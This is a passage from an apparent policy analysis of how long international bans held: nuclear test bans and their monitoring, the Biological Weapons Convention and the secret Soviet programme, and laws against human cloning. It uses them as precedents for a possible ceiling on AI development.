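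The Reagan administration refused to join the halt. It had abandoned talks on a comprehensive ban in 1982, and it argued that the United States needed tests as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States kept testing throughout the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February 1987, after nearly 19 months. The seismometers may have been the more lasting result, since by allowing them the Soviet government showed that it would now accept foreign monitoring on its territory.

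### The moratoria of the 1990s and the 1996 treaty

The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, when the military set off eight charges totalling 70 kilotons on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*. Gorbachev announced a new moratorium in October 1991, and this time Congress required the US government to reciprocate and resume treaty talks, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*. The United States tested for the last time on 23 September 1992. Britain had to stop as well, because it had been using the Nevada site.

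France also stopped testing in 1992, but President Jacques Chirac ended the moratorium in June 1995, and France carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996. (IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a post by the physicians' movement against nuclear war, wrongly lists France among the countries whose moratorium has held since 1992.) China had not stopped, and it tested until 29 July 1996. Both countries wanted to finish a series of tests before a treaty banned them.

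The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994 and ended in August 1996 without the required unanimity, because India objected. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999.

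By the end of November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Tonga became the latest in July. Nine of the 44 required states are missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists them:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
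- Russia signed and ratified, but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In September 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly stated that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a group of non-governmental organisations takes this as public confirmation that all signatories are already bound. But no court or inspector can enforce that duty, so it does not explain why governments that broke earlier promises have kept this one for so long.

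### Why states have mostly observed it

One reason is that a test of any militarily useful size is now very hard to hide. The CTBTO in Vienna, which is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, and others detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear rather than chemical.

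The network can detect a nuclear explosion of 500 tons or more anywhere in the world. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, gave this figure in a November 2026 interview with Черненко for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. That is half the size the network's designers aimed to detect, and about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1958 the experts at Geneva expected to detect only 90 percent of underground explosions of 5,000 tons.

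Countries that have not ratified the treaty help run the network. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification, and it still sends their data to Vienna. The United States finished its share in 2026 with a station in Antarctica, which the CTBTO certified on 5 October, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Each government has a reason to pay for the network, since it can also use the data to monitor its rivals.

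Detection is weakest for the smallest explosions. The treaty bans those too, but Floyd said the network will never be able to register explosions with yields close to zero. A government could also weaken the shock that a larger explosion sends into the surrounding rock by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to suspicions about China.

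On-site inspections could settle some doubtful cases, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert, the organisation's third such exercise (Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026)).

The nuclear powers have also found substitutes for testing. In a subcritical experiment, researchers use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction, so there is no nuclear explosion. Laboratories combine the results with computer simulations, laser experiments and records of old tests to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Lendon quotes Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, who says the advanced nuclear states are well beyond exploring whether their weapons will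 detonate reliably.

These substitutes are most useful to the countries with the most data. The United States can check its simulations against more than a thousand tests, while China has 45. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and would get a chance to catch up. The country with the most advanced programme therefore has a selfish reason to keep the ban, as well as any concern about an arms race.

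Substitutes do not replace everything that tests provided. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, argued at a conference in November 2026 that old tests had also shown how vehicles, military radios, ventilators and power equipment stood up to a nuclear blast and its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics. He said today's models of those effects come from transistors thousands of times larger than those in a phone. "I am not confident my stuff can survive," he said, according to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026). Luckey sells military equipment and Townhall is a partisan outlet, but the loss he describes is plausible. Not testing also makes it harder to develop new warhead designs, which is a main reason campaigners support the ban.

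Still, the nuclear powers kept the arsenals they had already proved through testing. Russia has more than 4,300 warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Lendon cites. Substitution helps a ban survive because countries gain less by breaking it. It also means the ban prevents less than its text suggests, since the activity it was meant to slow can continue by other means.

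Finally, each nuclear power expects its rivals to respond to a test by testing too. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it promised not to test as long as the United States did not. Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, repeated in November 2026 that Russia would respond proportionately to a test by the United States or any other country, Comănescu reports. In 1961 the United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and in 1998 Pakistan tested 17 days after India. A government considering a test can therefore expect only a short lead before others follow. However, if one country did test, the same threat would make further tests more likely, and Floyd fears a "domino effect".

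### The states that tested anyway

Three countries have openly tested since 1996, and none of them had signed the treaty. India, which had set off a single device in 1974 and called it peaceful, tested on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. North Korea carried out six tests between 9 October 2006 and 3 September 2017, and the CTBTO's stations detected all of them. After the first test, the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea stop, and it has imposed sanctions on the country ever since.

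Counting simultaneous explosions as one test, there have been fewer than a dozen since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the previous half-century.

France in 1960, China in 1964, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006 all ignored testing halts while their nuclear programmes were at an early stage. The existing nuclear powers were asking them to forgo data that those powers already had. Most of the five later stopped testing, and India and Pakistan have each observed a moratorium for 28 years. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and diplomatic pressure and sanctions also had a role, but the pattern suggests that halts hold best among countries that have already learned most of what they wanted to know from testing.

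### The position in December 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023 to match the United States, which had never ratified it. The withdrawal weakened the treaty's legal standing but did not change what either country did at its test sites.

The larger threat came in October 2025, when President Trump said on a visit to South Korea that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department is responsible for testing nuclear weapons and already does so in many ways. Some people thought Trump was talking about missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not clarify what he meant. On 5 November, a week after the announcement, President Putin told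 the Russian military to begin preparing for tests, according to Lendon.

Neither country has followed through. On 14 January 2026 the current period without a nuclear test became the longest yet, passing the one between Pakistan's last test in May 1998 and North Korea's first in October 2006. By early December 2026 it had lasted nine years and three months. On 3 December the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told Voice of America that she knew of no plans for another North Korean test but could not rule one out, as 조 reported in *유엔 군축 고위대표 “북한 추가 핵실험 배제 못 해”…CTBT 비준·NPT 복귀 촉구*.

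Governments disagree about whether anyone has tested secretly. In 2019 at least part of the US intelligence community concluded that Russia was conducting very low-yield tests. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of muffled low-yield tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Russia and China deny the charges. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, said in October that data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks about the day of the alleged 2020 test were inconclusive (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). He says only that no state is openly violating the treaty, which is a safer claim than IPPNW's that every signatory complies with it.

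The accusations could damage the ban even if they are false. Trump has justified his own plans by claiming that others test in secret, and a government that wants to test can cite any signal too faint to explain as evidence of cheating. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit ended when the two sides measured each other's explosions. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to assure others that nothing forbidden happens there. They would have to cooperate more than they do now. Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

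### How long each ban lasted

The table gives the length of each ban under the three counts, up to early December 2026. The 1958 halt is measured from the last Soviet test, the Soviet halt of 1985 and the French halt of 1992 from their announced starts, and the treaties from signing or adoption. However, compliance with the 150-kiloton limit is measured from March 1976.

| Ban | Legal life | Life among the parties | Worldwide life |
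|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet–British moratorium, 1958 | 14 months, when Eisenhower declared the US free to test, or 2 years 10 months, when testing resumed | 2 years 10 months | 15 months (France) |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 63 years, continuing | 63 years, continuing, if the 1965 debris and the 1979 flash do not count | 14 months (China) |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | 52 years, continuing | 50 years, continuing, with no proven breach | Under 8 months (China) |
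| Soviet unilateral halt, 1985 | Nearly 19 months | Nearly 19 months | Weeks (United States) |
| French moratorium, 1992 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 5 months | Weeks (United States, China) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | 30 years, continuing, but never in force | 30 years, continuing, or under 24 years if the US charge about June 2020 is right | 20 months (India) |

No ban lasted two years on the worldwide count, but all three treaties have lasted at least 30 years on the legal count. The three halts without a treaty all ended within four years. The treaties may have lasted longer more because of the circumstances than because they were formal agreements. The 1963 treaty exempted what the parties most wanted to do, and the 1996 treaty followed the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers had less use for new warheads. The American and Russian moratoria, which began before the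 1996 treaty and without a treaty obligation, have also lasted more than three decades.

The worldwide count understates what these bans achieved, because the parties' restraint still mattered after other countries tested. China's atmospheric tests added fallout, but far less than the superpowers would have added if they had also kept testing in the atmosphere. India's 1998 tests did not end the five older nuclear powers' halt to testing.

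The same mutual restraint has kept all three surviving treaties intact since the 1990s, so a forecaster who counts each treaty's years without a violation separately is counting some of the evidence three times. One treaty could still fail without the others. If the United States set off a 20-kiloton bomb under the Nevada desert and the debris stayed underground, it would break its commitment under the 1996 treaty but still comply with the other two.

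## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban broken in secret

Governments usually learned of forbidden nuclear tests within hours or days, because the explosions shook the ground or scattered debris. Biological weapons are much easier to hide. They are disease-causing microbes or toxins (poisons that living things make) that an army could spread to kill or disable people, livestock or crops.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited states from using biological weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) closed that gap. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. The treaty text,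 reproduced by NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, also required parties to destroy their existing weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force.

The two superpowers agreed on the convention fairly easily. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and less useful than the nuclear weapons the United States already had. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but it dropped that demand in March 1971. In August the two governments submitted identical drafts.

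The convention has no end date, but a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. According to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), East Germany's official gazette, the party must explain those events and give three months' notice. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement. No party has ever used the clause. Parties may have stayed in out of loyalty to the treaty, but the convention also has no inspectors, so a government that wanted biological weapons could stay in and cheat with fewer consequences than if it announced its departure.

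A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the convention on the first day and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records, along with the United States and Britain. Its army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and continued after the signing.

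In 1973 the Soviet leadership approved a large new programme to apply the latest genetics to biological weapons. A year later it set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. Some of its institutes did make medical products, which made the cover more convincing. Estimates of the programme's staff at its peak in the 1980s run from about 30,000 for Biopreparat alone to about 60,000 with the military and agricultural institutes included. The higher figure comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992, and nobody has been able to check it against complete Soviet records.

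The scientists worked on anthrax, plague, tularaemia and smallpox, among other diseases. They also tried to make bacteria that resisted several antibiotics at once, a type of experiment that the Berg letter had asked biologists to defer in 1974. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the government built a plant that, by Alibek's account, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a few months of war. The programme was much larger after the ban than before it.

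On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, interviewed the victims' families and worked out where each person had been in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the laboratory on the day of the leak. Animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away along the same line, a pattern that bad meat could not have produced. Meselson's team thought the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram.

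The accident did not end the programme. According to Alibek, it was the reason for moving large-scale anthrax production to Stepnogorsk.

### What outsiders suspected, and when they knew

American newspapers reported suspicions about Soviet plants, based on satellite photographs, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Rumours of the Sverdlovsk outbreak reached the West through emigrants, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation. The parties happened to be meeting in Geneva for their first review of the convention. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible at the time.

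The American government also made its accurate claims about Sverdlovsk easier to doubt. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined samples and concluded that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings. The government never withdrew the accusation.

Proof of the programme came from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and denied everything, although at one institute a junior employee told a British visitor that they were working on smallpox. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time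 of the leak, became president of an independent Russia at the end of that year. He confirmed the Soviet programme on 11 April 1992, according to the US State Department's yearly report on arms control compliance (2025).

| Event | Date | Time since the treaty came into force |
|---|---|---|
| The United States publicly asks about Sverdlovsk | March 1980 | 5 years |
| First formal US finding that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty | January 1984 | 8 years 10 months |
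| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 14 years 7 months |
| Yeltsin confirms the programme | April 1992 | 17 years |

The Soviet Union was already in breach when the treaty came into force, and the breach was publicly confirmed only 17 years later, 20 years after the signing. That confirmation depended on Pasechnik's defection and the fall of the Soviet state. Without them, outsiders might still be arguing about whether contaminated meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

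### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it, so it was not yet a party when it built its weapons. It experimented in the 1970s and began a serious programme in 1985. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin, which paralyses the muscles. It had also filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, but it did not use them.

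The ceasefire terms required Iraq to ratify the convention, which it did in June 1991, and to accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq told the inspectors it had never had biological weapons. When they visited its main production plant, at Al Hakam, Iraq said the plant made animal feed. The most damaging evidence came from trade records. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan, it admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents.

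The inspectors needed four years, even with powers that no sovereign state would normally accept and in a country that had just lost a war. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991. After ratification, Iraq was mostly hiding what it had done before, and the plant and expertise it was keeping.

South Africa, by contrast, was a full party when it began Project Coast in 1981. Scientists working for the military contaminated cigarettes and sugar with bacteria, apparently for assassinations. The details became public 17 years later, in 1998, at hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one. A state may need only a handful of people to break this ban, and a search for factories would miss them.

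### Why checking is hard

A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which only large and unusual plants can produce, and inspectors can weigh what goes in and what comes out. Because bacteria multiply, a state can keep a freezer of small vials and grow as much as it wants within days or weeks. It doesn't need a stockpile for inspectors to find, and they would learn very little from an inventory of the vials.

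The equipment is ordinary too. The steel tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and the machines that dry them are common in the food and drug industries. Tests that expose animals to aerosols look more like weapons work, but researchers also run them to develop vaccines and masks.

The treaty makes that overlap unavoidable because it prohibits microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may hold anthrax to develop a vaccine, but holding the same anthrax for an attack is illegal. Inspectors would have to judge intentions, whereas the monitors of a nuclear test ban only have to decide whether there was an explosion. Imperiale and Casadevall say the convention has no verification provisions partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. The State Department,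 which can draw on American intelligence, writes of Iran that it "remains difficult" to distinguish some permitted public health, drug and defence work from prohibited work.

Since 1987 the parties have exchanged yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories and past programmes. Nobody checks them. According to the State Department, North Korea has sent only one, in 1990, which said it had nothing to report. Russia regularly reports "nothing new to declare" about its defence research.

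### The protocol that failed, and the talks since

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. A working group began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and by spring 2001 its chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allowed a new organisation to make routine visits to some of them, and let any party request an investigation of a suspected breach.

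On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no further changes would make it acceptable. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and of its own defences against biological attack. Supporters of the draft replied that regular visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the working group's mandate, and the conference broke up without a result.

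On the first point, the American argument was strong. The visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 saw suspicious things but not proof, and the inspectors in Iraq took years even with far greater powers than the draft offered. But this was a poor reason for having no checks at all. The inspectors in Iraq did eventually get the truth, largely by asking about purchases that Iraq could not explain, and it is harder to run a programme with tens of thousands of employees while keeping a false story consistent through repeated visits. The American worry about secrets probably mattered at least as much. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, and the United States may have spared some of them from having to say so.

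For the next two decades the parties did not negotiate about verification. At a review conference in 2022 they created a new working group. The conference's president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, later said this decision had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". By August 2026 delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 percent of the group's draft text, including almost all the paragraphs on compliance and verification, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie. Those paragraphs concern what future discussions of verification might cover, so the parties were close to agreeing only on an agenda after four years of talks and more than fifty years of the treaty.

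The group's other main products would be two standing bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix name export controls as one of the most contested subjects left. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. The protocol negotiators of the 1990s had the same argument.

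The working group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Bencini warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether they should work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. A review conference in 2027 will take up whatever the group recommends.

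The American position may have shifted, though it is hard to say how far. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the parties to worry less about the details of the proposal and to use the political opening. In January 2026 The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* pointed out that there were hardly any details, since neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan. Software might help to sort through declarations, trade records and scientific papers, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

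Russia says it wants a binding protocol. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told a Moscow seminar that a protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" was one of the country's main priorities, Interfax reported. Russia has never opened its military laboratories, and given the Soviet record, other governments have reason to ask whether it would.

### Accusations in 2026

The State Department's April 2025 report accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention now. It says Russia has an offensive programme, which "absorbed" the Soviet one instead of dismantling it, and is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. It says North Korea, a party since 1987, has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and runs a national programme. The report is more cautious about China and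 Iran. It says China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, although it joined in 1984, and that Chinese military institutes now do research on toxins that "raises concern". It says Iran keeps the ability to turn legitimate research into weapons production if its leaders ask for it. The accused governments deny breaking the treaty.

These are accusations, and the public report contains little evidence that an outsider could test, because the rest is classified. The list also changes. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department named six countries in 2005 as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria, which are not among the four assessed in 2025. The best-known mistake concerned Iraq. In 2003 the United States confidently told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories, but American investigators found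 none after the invasion. Earlier, American intelligence had been slow to prove that a huge programme did exist.

Russia's main accusation is that the United States financed military biological work in Ukraine. American money did go to Ukrainian laboratories, but the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* explains that it was never secret and came from a programme to secure dangerous microbes after the Soviet Union collapsed. In March 2022 the UN said it had no information about a violation by either country. Russia then became the first state to bring a formal complaint under the convention to the Security Council, which rejected its request for an investigation that November.

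The charge drew new attention in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released documents on American support for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. The laboratories researched pathogens, some of them dangerous, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. This does not show that any of them made weapons. In September, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that Ukraine and the United States had still not answered Russia's questions, Kommersant reported.

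The convention has no inspectors. The nearest thing to an impartial check is a procedure for the UN secretary-general to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but it does not cover secret development. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the procedure's rules, which date from 1990, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Updating the rules could be sensible or could weaken them, depending on what the 18 states want to change, which they did not specify in their statement.

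### Fifty years in law, none among the parties

The convention was signed more than 54 years ago, has 189 parties by UNODA's count, and shows no sign of formally ending. But measured by compliance, it lasted zero years, both among its parties and worldwide, because one of its three depositaries was in breach from the start. No other ban examined so far has such a wide gap between how long it formally lasted and how long it was obeyed. Someone judging it in 1978 from public evidence would have recorded three years of good compliance.

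The breaches also came unusually early. The Soviet Union brought an existing programme into the treaty, and if the American accusations are right, so did China and North Korea. The risk of a breach was highest when states joined and those with secret programmes had to decide whether to give them up, so a constant yearly failure rate would describe this ban badly.

The ban arguably failed, since it did not stop the most capable programme in the world. It may even have encouraged that programme, because the Soviet Union could expect to be the only superpower with such weapons once the United States had destroyed its own. Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating as well, until he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Without inspections, a country that complied could not reassure one that suspected it of cheating, which hurt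 both sides.

The ban looks more successful if we consider its effect on other countries. No government now admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, and states that want them must work in secret. Secrecy is a handicap because a government cannot threaten anyone with weapons it denies having, its scientists cannot publish their work, and any of them may defect, as Pasechnik did. Most of the 189 parties have probably never tried to acquire biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall add that in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent.

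The rarity of biological weapons use since 1972 is weaker evidence for the convention than it seems. States seldom used these weapons before then either, the main exception being Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s, and the Geneva Protocol already prohibited their use. The United States had also given up its programme unilaterally, more than two years before the treaty was signed. The convention made that decision harder to reverse and probably discouraged many smaller states from starting programmes. It seems to have kept the number of programmes low but done almost nothing to restrain the Soviet Union.

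How reassuring that is depends on how much harm one violator can do. The Soviet weapons were never used in a war, so the world survived one major party's complete failure to comply. A ceiling on AI would be less able to survive such a violation if a single secret project could reach superintelligence, and the ceiling's supporters would need to detect a breach in much less than 17 years.

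## Human cloning and heritable gene editing: bans on techniques that did not yet work safely

Governments banned human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit before anyone could do either safely, whereas armies already knew how to make the biological weapons that states renounced. Cloning a person would mean making a child with the same DNA as someone living or dead. Heritable editing would alter an egg, sperm or embryo before a pregnancy. Doctors also legally edit patients' blood or liver cells, but the patients' children do not inherit those changes.

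Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, and the only three children publicly known to have deliberately edited genes all came from one experiment in China. The bans may deserve little credit for these low numbers, because a ban restrains only people who want to do the forbidden thing and could do it, and for most of the past thirty years there may have been hardly any such people.

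### Laws against cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an udder cell of an adult ewe. The researchers removed the chromosomes from unfertilised eggs, fused each egg with an udder cell and started it dividing. Of 277 fused eggs, 29 grew into embryos good enough to transfer to surrogate mothers, and one became a lamb.

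On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. He also gave his National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise him. In June the commission concluded that trying to clone a child would be morally unacceptable at that time, mainly because it was unsafe. It recommended a law banning such attempts that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to look at the evidence again.

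Clinton sent Congress a bill for a five-year ban on cloning a person, but it never passed. The House passed a stricter bill with no time limit in 2001 and again in 2003. Those bills would also have banned cloning embryos for research, and they stalled in the Senate, where many members wanted to allow that research. The United States still has no federal law specifically against cloning a person. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has maintained since 1998 that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, and some states have their own bans.

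California came closest to following the commission's advice. In 1997 it adopted a five-year moratorium, and the expiry date forced a review, as the commission had intended. In 2002, shortly before the moratorium ran out, the legislature made it permanent.

In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature a protocol prohibiting any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It has been in force since March 2001. Britain never signed it. British ministers believed that a 1990 law on embryos already covered cloning, but the High Court ruled on 15 November 2001 that it did not, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. An Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, was then promising to clone a baby. By 4 December Parliament had passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it punishable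 by up to ten years in prison to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation.

Higher courts later overturned the ruling, which meant the older law had covered clones all along. Parliament then repealed the 2001 Act and moved the ban into the main law on embryos from October 2009. Counting only the years the Act was in force would suggest that the ban ended after eight years, but cloning a baby never became legal in Britain.

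In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning to produce a child, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also prohibit cloning embryos for research. Britain and other countries that allowed such research refused. After more than three years, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The nuclear powers had secured their 1963 test ban treaty by leaving out the tests they disagreed about. By insisting on a wider cloning ban, its supporters lost a binding ban on the part that nearly everyone accepted.

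### Why nobody has cloned a person

An adult cell uses only some of its genes. Chemical marks on the DNA, and on the proteins it winds around, keep the others switched off. For a clone to develop normally, the egg that receives this DNA has to clear those marks within hours, and it usually clears only some of them. Most cloned embryos therefore die, and some animals that reach birth have faulty lungs, hearts or placentas. A doctor trying to clone a person would need eggs from many women and dozens of surrogate mothers, most of whom would not carry a pregnancy to term, and a child who was born might die within days.

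A few people claimed to have tried anyway. On 27 December 2002, Clonaid announced that a cloned girl had been born, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA. The company was linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, said in January 2004 that he had put a cloned embryo into a woman. He reported that she did not become pregnant.

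Demand was also weak. Infertile couples who want a child related to one of them can usually use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mostly appeal to people who have no eggs or sperm and refuse donors, or to people who want a copy of a particular person, though the copy would still be a different person. In American polls more than four in five people call human cloning morally wrong, so a doctor who succeeded could expect notoriety and perhaps the loss of a licence.

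Animal cloning shows that safety is the most important of these obstacles. Companies clone pet dogs, cats and horses for customers who pay tens of thousands of dollars. The business can tolerate failed pregnancies because people don't consider them a scandal in animals. In humans, the failures would be miscarriages and dead children, which doctors would refuse to risk even if no law banned cloning.

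For some years, primates also seemed impossible to clone. In 2003 American researchers who had failed to clone rhesus monkeys concluded that the methods of the time could not work, because removing an egg's chromosomes also removed proteins the egg needed to divide properly. In January 2018 a Shanghai institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced the birth of two cloned macaques. The team had treated the embryos with a drug and with instructions for making an enzyme that removes some of the old chemical marks.

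With cells from a macaque fetus, the team started six pregnancies in 21 surrogates and got two healthy babies. With cells from an adult, it started 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates, but only two babies were born alive and both soon died. The method therefore worked for copying a fetus, which is of little use to anyone who wants to copy an adult. In 2024 researchers at the institute described a rhesus monkey, also cloned from fetal cells, that had lived for more than two years. It was the only survivor from 113 embryos.

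Cloning macaques removed the best reason to think that cloning a person was biologically impossible, but the success rates were still far too low for a doctor to justify trying it. The early steps already work in human cells. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them in 2013, and a team led by Dieter Egli in New York did the same in 2014 with cells from a diabetic woman. The remaining step is to start a pregnancy, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done that in the nearly nine years since the macaques.

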